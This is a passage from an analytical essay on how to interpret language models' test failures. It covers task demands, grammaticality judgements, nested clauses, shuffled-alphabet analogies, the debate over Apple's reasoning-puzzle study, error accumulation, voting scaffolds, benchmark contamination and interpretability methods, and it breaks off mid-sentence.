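A critic can check the first condition by giving the model a version of the test without the supposed demand. If the score doesn't rise, the excuse fails. This works only if the inflationist has said what the demand is. Someone who says only that "something about the test" was unfair can repeat the complaint about every new version. A rise in the score supports the excuse but doesn't prove it, because the new version might contain a hint or be easier to guess. Testing the demand by itself therefore also helps. A model that failed a puzzle because it can't count should also fail when a tester simply asks it to count.

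Experiments alone can't settle whether the second condition holds, because the answer depends on how people define the ability. Reading small print is plainly independent of knowing history, but finding the subject of a sentence is part of making the verb agree with it. In less obvious cases, a critic can't show that the condition fails unless both sides accept the same definition. Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking at the cause of the failure. On their proposal, the failure counts against the ability itself if the cause lies in the parts of the system that produce the model's successes, and a task demand is to blame if the cause lies in parts that play no role in them.

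### Asking models about grammar

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3, called davinci2 and davinci3, and the ChatGPT of February 2023 "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences covering eight points of grammar, half of them correct, and asked about each one ten times. Davinci2 was right 59% of the time, davinci3 56% and ChatGPT 57%, when guessing would give 50%. Davinci3 said yes 89% of the time, so it was right about nearly all the correct sentences and wrong about most of the others. All three models sometimes changed their answers when asked the same question again. Eighty people who judged the same sentences were far better at rejecting the incorrect ones, and their answers became steadier with repetition.

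Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models had not understood the task. They replied that models issue a warning when they can't carry out a request, and that none had appeared. This reply is weak because a model that misinterprets a question may answer it without any warning. They argue more convincingly that if inflationists may dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, the claim that models have human-like language ability becomes unfalsifiable. But an inflationist can avoid this problem by specifying which demand of the test caused the failure and predicting what the model will do without it.

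Hu and Levy (2023) identify a possible demand in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. To answer a question about a sentence, a model must distinguish good English from bad and also report the distinction. Researchers can avoid the reporting step by reading the model's probabilities. For example, a model that has learned subject-verb agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Hu and Levy compared this method with direct questions on six models and four tasks, and reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The two methods also agreed less as the questions became less like ordinary word prediction.

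*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) used the method to re-examine the 80 sentences. It paired each sentence with a near copy that differed only in the point of grammar being tested, and counted a model as right if it gave the grammatical version a higher probability. Davinci2 and davinci3 got all or nearly all the pairs right, except on centre embedding, which places one clause inside another. People also found those sentences hard, judging only 47.1% of them correctly. The more improbable a sentence was under the model, compared with its partner, the fewer people accepted it (the correlations were −0.74 and −0.67).

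Hu and colleagues also checked whether the test was unfair because people had pressed one of two keys while the models had answered freely. When the models were given the same instructions as people, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people on Dentella and colleagues' own answer key. Davinci3 no longer favoured answering yes, but it and davinci2 still scored near chance. The free format therefore doesn't explain those two models' low accuracy, so that excuse fails the first condition.

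### The critics' reply

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from the original one. They also criticised the scoring of the rerun with human instructions. A model that should have replied with C for correct or N for incorrect wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which Hu and colleagues counted as a right answer. How far this undermines the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 depends on how common such replies were.

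Their main objection was that comparing two sentences is different from judging one. A sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, whatever it is compared with. If a model's probabilities reflect whether a sentence is grammatical, they argued, a single cut-off should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they could find classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly, about the same as the models' accuracy in the original test.

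A single probability cut-off is a poor test of grammar because a sentence's probability also depends on its length, how rare its words are, and how unusual its message is. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives the example of "The moons emerge", which is grammatical but which people on Earth rarely have reason to say. A model might therefore give it a lower probability than an ungrammatical sentence about a single moon.

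Researchers had corrected for length and rare words before this dispute began. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes a 2017 study that used models' probabilities to predict how natural people would find a sentence. The most successful formula was

SLOR = (log Pₘ(S) − log Pᵤ(S)) / |S|,

where Pₘ(S) is the probability the model gives to sentence S, Pᵤ(S) is the probability based only on how common each word is, and |S| is the sentence's length. Subtracting the second term corrects for rare words, and dividing by |S| corrects for length. The correction is not ad hoc, since researchers had adopted it for independent reasons. It doesn't correct for an unusual message, but comparing two nearly identical sentences largely does.

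Leivada and colleagues still have a point, because the comparison shows that a model's probabilities reflect a rule, but not that the model can use the rule to judge a sentence when asked, as people can. The wrong answers davinci3 gave are therefore little evidence against the claim that it had learned much of English grammar, but strong evidence against the claim that it could judge grammar as people do.

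### Whether demands affect weaker models more

Task demands tend to trouble younger children more than older ones. Hu and Frank predicted that weaker language models would likewise show a larger gap between demanding and less demanding tests. If weak models lacked the abilities being tested, they should do equally badly on both kinds of test.

Hu and Frank tested models of different sizes and at different stages of training. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model with reading its probabilities. For number patterns and trick questions, they compared having the model write an answer with checking which of several answers it gave the highest probability. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The more demanding methods, asking the model and having it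 write an answer, gave lower scores in all four areas, and the gap was largest for smaller and less trained models.

If writing an answer places an extra demand on weaker models, the gap between their scores when choosing an answer and when writing one should shrink as models improve. This was a new prediction that could have failed, so its success supports the excuse better than the original low scores do. But on the trick questions, guessing could produce the same pattern. A model that chooses at random between the right answer and the tempting one scores 50%, while a model that writes random prices scores close to 0%. As models improve and guess less, that gap would shrink even if writing an answer imposed no extra demand. The grammar results are more convincing because guessing scores 50% with either method.

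The excuse that having to answer a question holds models back may no longer apply to newer ones. Lappin reports a 2026 experiment by Jang and others, who asked people and models to rate sentences published after the models' training. GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with people's (1 is perfect agreement). Two small open models, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, reached 0.88 and 0.84. The probabilities these two assigned to the sentences matched people's ratings less well, at 0.72 and 0.79, so answering a question evidently did not hold them back. Llava-1.5, which had not learned to follow prompts, showed the older pattern, with a correlation of only 0.39 for its ratings but more than 0.7 for its probabilities. *For GPT-4 as with Humans* (2025) also found that GPT-4's judgements paralleled people's on sentences in which related words are far apart.

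An inflationist who blamed davinci3's failure on the question format therefore can't assume that the same excuse applies when a newer model misjudges a sentence. They need to show that the format still lowers the newer model's performance.

### Nested sentences

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models could handle one clause inside another. In "The keys that the man holds are…", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". Four versions of GPT-2 did well on such sentences, and the largest was almost perfect. Lakretz and colleagues then added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are…". The models made more mistakes, especially on the inner verb. When that verb's subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural, the models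 chose the wrong form more often than the right one.

The human results came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). People also found the longer sentences harder but stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that models fell short in recursive processing, the ability to apply a rule to its own output, which many linguists consider a hallmark of human language.

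The conditions differed, however. The earlier experiment used Italian, and GPT-2 was tested in English. People also had instructions, training and feedback, but the models had no examples or explanation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) recounts how Andrew Lampinen tried to make the comparison fairer by giving another model, Chinchilla, a few example sentences before each question. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that even trained people seemed to score near chance the first few times they met the hardest structures.

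According to Lappin, two examples were enough for a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla to do at least as well as people. A 70-billion-parameter version outscored people on almost all the structures, and both versions improved with eight examples. Two examples gave the models less information than people had received in their instructions.

Chinchilla was much larger than GPT-2, so the examples might not fully account for its better performance. But Millière notes that GPT-3, which was larger still, failed on the hard sentences when given no examples. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

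Some critics deny that better conditions could reveal hidden competence in a model. Hu and Levy quote the linguist Roni Katzir, who wrote in 2023 that when models fail "it is their competence that is at fault". *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) makes a similar argument about the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". People struggle with it, but linguists attribute the difficulty to limited memory rather than a gap in people's grammar. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change a model's behaviour on such sentences. Lampinen's results suggest that a model's failures can depend on conditions, since the same model did better with eight examples than with two.

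A critic could reply that the examples taught Chinchilla how to handle nested sentences. To rule this out, a tester can use examples that explain the task without containing the difficult structure. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) did this in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, when they asked people and 31 models the same questions about sentences chosen to be confusing. The table shows results for three of the seven sentence types, with the OpenAI models set to do little reasoning before answering.

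| Sentence | Question | People | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | 32% | 98% | 98% |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? (Literally, yes) | 28% | 64% | 83% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? | 42% | 95% | 65% |

*Percentages are average accuracy on all sentences of each type.*

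The models' large lead on the first type doesn't show that they know more grammar than people. The people saw one word at a time, for less than half a second each, and had five seconds to answer the question, while the models had the whole sentence available. The test was therefore unfair to people in much the same way as the earlier comparison was unfair to models. Still, 98% on sentences with two nested clauses is strong evidence that the conclusion about GPT-2 doesn't apply to current models.

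### Analogies with a shuffled alphabet

In the dispute over analogies, the supposed task demand is closer to the ability being tested. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, the model is shown ABC changing to ABE and must change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ.

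Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tried similar problems with the alphabet in a different order, and the models did worse. For example, if the new alphabet begins J, W, C, P, A, T, K, D and JWC changes to JWA, then PAT should change to PAD, because the rule is still to move the last letter forward two places. Lewis and Mitchell took the lower scores as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

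In 2024, Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new version also required counting. The solver has to find T in the unfamiliar alphabet and count two places forward, and language models couldn't count reliably without tools. They tested this explanation by letting a model write and run code, and reported that it could then solve such problems. Millière and Rathkopf think counting could explain the drop. People also have to keep track of positions, but this is easy when they can see the alphabet.

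A deflationist can answer that reasoning by analogy includes applying a relation to unfamiliar material, so counting places is not separate from the ability. That seems too strict when a model identifies the rule but gives the wrong letter. A person who said "move it two places" and then miscounted would have made a counting mistake. The deflationist's answer is more convincing when the model never identifies the rule.

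The result with code supports Webb, Holyoak and Lu to the extent that the model had to find the rule before writing a program to apply it. If the program tried many rules until one fitted, it would have done some of the reasoning too. To help separate the explanations, a tester could also ask the model to state the rule in words and, without mentioning an analogy, ask which letter comes two places after T. If the model reliably named the right letter but still failed the analogies, that would be strong evidence against blaming its failures on counting.

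### When people make the same mistake

An inflationist can also accept that a test was fair but point out that competent people fail it too. Grzankowski and colleagues compare models' mistake on the altered surgeon riddle with the Moses illusion, people's failure to notice that a question about Moses and the Ark should name Noah instead. Early or small models often missed the error in that question too.

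How much this comparison helps depends on how often people make the mistake. A failure multiplies the odds that a model has an ability by

P(failure | ability) / P(failure | no ability).

If both sides agree that people have the ability, people's failure rate on a question gives a rough estimate of how likely a model with the ability would be to fail it. Suppose a model without the ability would always give the usual answer to the altered surgeon riddle, where that answer is wrong. If half of all people gave it too, a model's mistake would halve the odds that it has the ability. If only one person in 20 did, the mistake would divide the odds by 20.

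Grzankowski and colleagues give no human failure rate for the altered riddle, and the Moses illusion doesn't show how often people would make this particular mistake. The comparison is therefore only an analogy, and Grzankowski and colleagues call such cases suggestive. They also compare the plausible but untrue details that models sometimes add to a human memory error. People who study a list containing "bed", "rest" and "dream" often falsely remember seeing "sleep". This too is only an analogy, because people and models have not taken the same test.

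Newer models still make mistakes like the one on the surgeon riddle, but apparently not often. Such mistakes made up about 8% of the wrong answers in the 2026 test by Kelly and colleagues. If that share holds for the five best models, they made such a mistake on at most about one question in 300.

Amouyal and colleagues' results come closer to evidence because people and models answered the same questions. More than half of people's answers about sentences like the one about the chef were wrong, so a single wrong answer from a model is weak evidence that it doesn't know English. The types of sentence that were hard for people also tended to be hard for larger models, and for o4-mini the rank correlation across the seven types was 0.93. However, people had a time limit, which probably raised their error rate, and the models did not. GPT-5's score on the chef type rose from 65% to 94% when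 it could reason for longer, so people's error rate may be too lenient a standard for the models.

*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much human scores can depend on test conditions. It revisits a 2024 study in which people scored about 90% on a reading test and outperformed every model. In one item, test-takers read who kissed whom among Cleo, Alice and Mary, and answer whether Mary was kissed. The expected answer is no, because the text doesn't mention anyone kissing her.

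Rakshit and colleagues gave the items to 120 new participants. Those who could look back at the text while answering scored 85%, and those who couldn't scored 73%. GPT-4's score in the original study fell between the two, so whether it did better than people depends on which group is the right comparison. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the group that couldn't look back, because people normally read without searching the text for an answer. But a model has access to the whole text when it answers, so the group that could look back is the closer match. o1-mini and GPT-5 outscored both groups.

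They also found that people and some models made mistakes for a similar reason. Two-fifths of the items concerned actions that people often return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. It is natural to infer that someone who kissed a friend was kissed back, but the answer key counted this as an error. People made more errors on these items, as did Bard and Gemini, the two weakest models. This is better evidence of a shared difficulty than similar overall scores would be, because a shared difficulty of this kind predicts which items people and models will get wrong.

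Some of the models' recorded errors may not have been errors. Rakshit and colleagues asked new participants to check 840 of the models' free-text answers from the original study. The participants judged that 191 answers marked wrong were right and 54 marked right were wrong, with at least four-fifths of those who checked each answer agreeing.

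## Putting failures down to limits on computation or output

An inflationist can argue that a model sometimes fails because the tester allowed it too few tokens to work through the problem or finish its answer, just as a student may fail without pen and paper. Testers can measure this task demand by counting tokens and raising the limit.

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it produces, so it can do very little work on a long problem if it has to answer at once. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more calculation and read its earlier results. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then named some of the words and asked for the sum of their values. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters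 could not reliably add more than about six values. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, could add more than 100.

If a limit on computation or output caused a failure, the model should do better when the limit is raised, as GPT-5 did on the sentences about the chef. The excuse fails if a model gets the answer wrong while well below the limit. Researchers at Apple reported failures of this kind in June 2025.

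### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. They used puzzles instead of maths exams to raise the difficulty gradually and avoid questions that might have leaked into the models' training data.

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
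- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

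Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size. They let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move failed the whole answer. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both fell to about zero. In Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight disks. Near the sizes where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models started to write less, although they had tokens left. They concluded that the models had failed to develop "generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

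"The Illusion of Thinking" also reports that putting a solution procedure in the prompt hardly changed accuracy. For Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that finding the method was not the main difficulty, because the procedure determines every move. The procedure for Checker Jumping only tells the model to try each legal move and back out of dead ends. The model still had to search for the solution, so its failure there is much weaker evidence that it can't follow instructions.

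### Output length

A Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and writing down a move takes about 10 tokens. The full list therefore needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and the second figure is over the token limit. This makes 13 disks an unfair test, and Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles that large from their revised paper. Twelve disks may also be unfair, because the prompt told models to write out the complete list whenever they explored a solution, and a draft plus a final answer would not fit. The limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list needs only about 2,550 tokens.

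The best-known reply to Apple at first seemed to show that output limits could explain the collapse. In the original version of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) assumed that a model might repeat all its earlier moves each time it added a new one. The number of tokens would then grow as about 5 × (2ⁿ)² for n disks, and models would run out of room at six or seven disks, close to where their accuracy collapsed. Readers pointed out that the models don't write like this. In the corrected version, Lawsen puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks and acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before that.

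Lawsen then switched to another excuse, that models stop early because they underestimate how much they can write. In one transcript, a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". Lawrence Chan (2025) gives better evidence in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, which repeated part of the experiment. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the puzzle needed too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and then write a wrong list of moves without working through the algorithm. This probably explains why the models wrote less on larger puzzles. An inflationist can fairly say that skipping the work doesn't show that a model can't do it. But Chan saw this skipping only with nine or more disks, and accuracy had already begun to fall at seven or eight.

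A tester can check the excuse more directly by asking for a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, running 10 trials for each number of disks from three to ten. Each prompt started from the position the model had reached in its previous answer. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, although no single answer had to be long. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks. Their moves were mostly legal but went in loops.

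These results are evidence that output length is not the whole explanation, but the new task may be harder in one respect. A model shown a half-finished puzzle has to work out what should come next from the position alone, whereas one writing the full list can continue a pattern it began at the start.

Another way to shorten the output is to ask for a program that prints the moves. Lawsen reported that several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could write one for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable figures. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well established and probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. They are right about this puzzle, but a program for a version with a newly invented rule would be better evidence.

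Chan also doubts that people would pass. Chan expects to make mistakes writing out the 1,023 moves for ten disks by hand, and would write a script instead. Shojaee and colleagues give no human scores for any of the four puzzles, so nobody can say at which sizes people would fail too, as this excuse requires.

### Impossible puzzles

Apple's first version of River Crossing mistakenly included impossible puzzles. It used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, but a boat that size can get at most five pairs across. The researchers tested models on puzzles with six or more pairs and marked them wrong for not solving them.

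A failure on an impossible puzzle is not evidence, because P(a|h) is zero. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They say this doesn't affect their conclusion, because most models already failed at three pairs, where the boat holds two and the solution takes 11 crossings. On this point they are right, since impossibility explains the failures on the large puzzles but not on the small ones.

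Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble when the boat held two, as it did in Apple's three-pair puzzles, so not every reasoning model of 2025 failed at three pairs. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

The 100-pair puzzle that the model solved is simple because the boat holds four, so one pair can row back and forth and bring over one new pair each time. This takes 197 crossings and never breaks the rule. The success still shows that the model could write a correct list of nearly 200 moves when the pattern was simple, which is almost as many as eight disks require. With five pairs and a boat for three, there are very few ways to succeed, so the model has to search for one.

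Chan noticed that the models did much better with three pairs and a boat for two when the prompt used one of the puzzle's usual names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", instead of actors and agents. Sometimes the final answer was right even though the written reasoning had never reached it. Both observations suggest that the models were recalling a published solution. Chan, who thinks the Apple paper overclaims, calls this the best argument in its favour.

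### A rebuttal that began as a joke

Lawsen wrote the reply to Apple with the model Claude Opus, which was originally listed as lead author under the name "C. Opus". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's later explanation that the reply was "obvious satire" that readers mistook for serious research. The Decoder reported that Lawsen found the reply's sudden popularity "kind of scary". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used the story to criticize people who had shared the reply, and dismissed the reply's objections as nitpicking.

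Although the reply was a joke and the token arithmetic in its first version was wrong, its objection about impossible puzzles was right, and Apple changed its paper. The episode is better evidence about the people who passed the reply on, many of whom evidently hadn't checked an excuse that suited them. Some researchers still cite the reply as ordinary evidence. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) mention the test in which models wrote programs as a sign that the models' planning is intact. They don't mention how few trials there were, and they describe the program as Python, though Lawsen had asked for Lua.

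### Accumulated slips

A model could have fully learned the method and still fail a long puzzle because it occasionally gets a move wrong. If each move has an independent probability p of being right, the probability that all m moves are right is pᵐ. The table shows this probability for two values of p.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect list at 99.9% per move | At 99.33% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
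| 7 | 127 | 88% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | about 0% |

At 99.9% accuracy per move, the decline is too slow to match Apple's results. The lower figure, 99.33%, is calculated from the score of DeepSeek-R1, which solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. At that accuracy, a model would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, an average of less than one success in 25 samples. Each extra disk doubles the number of chances to make a mistake, so a sudden collapse doesn't have to mean that the model lacks something it needs for larger puzzles.

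Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first mistake usually comes early, around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so with ten. This is strong evidence that the models weren't running out of tokens, but not evidence against slips, because if slips happen at a steady rate, the first one comes equally early however long the list is. With 99.33% accuracy per move, half of all attempts would contain a mistake by about move 100.

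Other details fit a steady error rate less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, so larger puzzles may raise the error rate from the start. When Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, without randomness, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. Random choices were therefore not the main cause of the mistakes, though a model can also err by giving the wrong token the highest probability.

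Sinha and colleagues studied slips separately from planning. In their running-sum task, the prompt supplies the method and the numbers, so the model only has to look up each value and add it. In one experiment, models received one word per turn and had to give the new total without written reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 totals right.

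Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. The more of these answers were wrong, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Larger models lost less accuracy from the length of the task, but not from earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

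If accuracy did stay constant, the number of steps a model could complete with probability s would be

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 690 steps without an error. At 99.99%, that rises to about 6,900 steps. A small improvement on each step can turn near-certain failure on a long task into probable success. When Sinha and colleagues asked for the whole sum in one answer, GPT-5 could add 2,176 values with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

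Sinha and colleagues argue that testers should not mistake failures of execution for an inability to reason. A deflationist can answer that following a procedure reliably is part of reasoning. Whether that answer works depends on what the model got wrong. Someone who forgets to carry a one while adding a long column of figures has made a slip, unlike someone who never carries because they haven't learned to add. Apple's overall accuracy figures don't separate these two kinds of error, because a 255-move solution with one wrong move gets the same score as one with 200.

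### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported a perfect solution to Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in long reasoning, and surrounded it with an ordinary computer program, or scaffolding. For each move, the system worked as follows:

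- The program started a new prompt with the rules, the previous move, the current position and a procedure. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves it where it is.
- The model replied with the next move and the position it would produce.
- The program threw away replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.
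- It kept asking until one reply was three votes ahead of any other, then used the winning position in the next prompt.

Voting accounts for most of the reliability. Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with each other. The right reply then gains a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If the model has a 0.999 chance of getting each move right, a system without voting should make about 1,000 mistakes in a million moves. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to be accepted, the expected number is about 0.001. The calculation assumes that mistakes on the same move are independent. A few moves were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 votes. In two of the wrong replies for that move, the model had read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one.

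Voting makes errors more likely on moves that a model usually gets wrong. Pushkin and Abbé tried a similar method on Checker Jumping, also with a winning strategy in the prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour but only 16% with 12. It got nearly every move right, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few, and extra votes made those mistakes more likely. Different models had trouble with different moves.

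The typical mistake was leaving out an "R" when copying a long row of identical letters. Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but leave that experiment for later. If numbering removed most of the mistakes, the failure would have more to do with notation than with planning, much like miscounting the letters in "strawberry". They got better results by having the model predict eight moves ahead and combining overlapping predictions. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17.

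Finishing the million-move puzzle is no evidence that the model can plan, because a conventional program could follow the same procedure in a few lines of code. The scaffolding kept track of the position, supplied the method and caught the mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution and not insight, though they add that models usually suggest this same strategy when nobody gives them one. The model's own contribution was to apply a written rule to an unfamiliar position, which it did correctly about 999 times in 1,000. That is good evidence against the claim that language models can't follow a logical procedure, but it doesn't contradict Apple's narrower finding that the models of early 2025 couldn't keep going unaided through one long answer.

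The scaffolding is like pen and paper when it stores the position, but more like a tutor when it supplies the procedure and assigns one small step at a time. To separate the model's contribution from the scaffolding's more precisely, researchers could remove one kind of help at a time. If the system still worked without the strategy in the prompt, the model would deserve credit for the plan as well. They could also put a weaker model in the same scaffolding. Voting can't correct a model that is wrong on most attempts, so any difference in results would come from the models.

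The same question arises over tools. Chan asks why anyone should judge a model alone when chatbots come with a code interpreter, which lets them write and run programs. Shojaee and colleagues compare their test to a maths exam that bans software because the teacher wants to know what the student understands. Whether to allow tools depends on the hypothesis being tested. An inflationist who claims that a model is competent alone can't support the claim with what it did using tools, and a deflationist who shows that the model fails alone hasn't shown that the model and its tools together can't reason.

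### "The next model will do it"

An inflationist can also accept that a model failed a fair test but predict that its successor will pass. The inflationist is then defending only the broader claim that nothing about language models in general prevents them from doing the task.

Past progress gives that defence some support. Chan recalls that GPT-3 could barely add two-digit numbers in 2020, while by mid-2025 models could often finish software tasks that take a person an hour. Chan concludes that anyone who calls a limitation fundamental should explain why it will persist as models improve. Failures by one generation of models on four puzzles don't provide such an explanation. But past improvement doesn't show that any particular failure will disappear, and a prediction that it will can't be proved wrong unless it includes a date.

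Deflationists reply that some of the improvement is illusory because developers patch failures once they become widely known. A developer can add thousands of similar puzzles to the training data, and the next model will solve the famous puzzle without being any better at reasoning. Marcus cites work with Ernest Davis in which models did much worse on contest problems when testers gave them the problems within six hours of the contest, before anyone could easily train on them. He also cites a coding benchmark designed to resist leaks, on which models scored zero on the hardest problems. That score is weak evidence of patching by itself, because new problems may be harder than old ones.

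Shojaee and colleagues' paper deals with this better by comparing scores on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, but the models scored lower. If the 2025 exam was no harder, the models' higher 2024 scores suggest that the 2024 questions had leaked into their training data. Different people took the two exams, so the comparison isn't exact.

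Patching doesn't easily explain every gain. GPT-5 came out before Sinha and colleagues published their running-sum task, so its developer could not have been repairing a publicised failure on that task. Testers can also generate new lists of words and numbers at any time, though GPT-5 may have trained on similar exercises.

Unpublished variants allow a more general test. When researchers publish a failure, they can write a second set of equally hard puzzles and keep it private. After the next model appears, they test it on both sets:

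estimated effect of patching = gain on published puzzles − gain on unpublished puzzles.

Suppose the old model scored 10% on each set. If the new one scores 90% on the published set and 85% on the private one, patching explains about five points of the gain. If it scores 90% and 20%, patching explains about 70 points. The private puzzles should differ from the published ones in their rules, not just their names. Otherwise, training on the published puzzles could raise both scores. Researchers also need a new private set for each round, since a developer may be able to keep the prompts that testers send to its model.

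A dated prediction makes the inflationist's claim just as testable if it specifies the test conditions. For example, an inflationist could predict that by the end of 2027 some public model will solve at least 20 of 25 ten-disk puzzles with a newly invented rule, each in a single answer and without tools or voting. If no model does, the inflationist should become less confident. A success would count most against a deflationist who had said beforehand that the barrier was fundamental. If nobody had published the rule before the test, critics couldn't attribute the success to patching.

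## Checking the explanations by looking inside the model

A language model could answer questions correctly by recalling the answers, following a surface cue or applying a general procedure. If all three would produce the same score, the score isn't evidence for any one over the others. But the computations would differ, and researchers who have the model's weights can examine them. Millière and Buckner describe the aim of this work, called mechanistic interpretability, as finding the circuit (the part of the network) that produces a behaviour and working out what that circuit computes.

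### Probing and intervention

A network represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. Researchers train a much simpler program, called a probe, to predict some fact from the activations alone, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry that information.

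A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The heat of a car's engine carries information about how long the car has been running, but the car doesn't use that information to steer. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

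They also describe how to use an intervention to diagnose a mistake. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads "plural", and changing the activations to "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably got the subject's number wrong. If the probe already reads "singular", the mistake more likely happened in a later step.

### A network that adds on a circle

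The clearest example of a hidden competence comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small network on addition modulo 113, in which totals start again from 0 at 113, much as hours do on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

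It soon got every training pair right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. By examining the finished network's weights, Nanda and colleagues found that it added numbers by turning them into angles:

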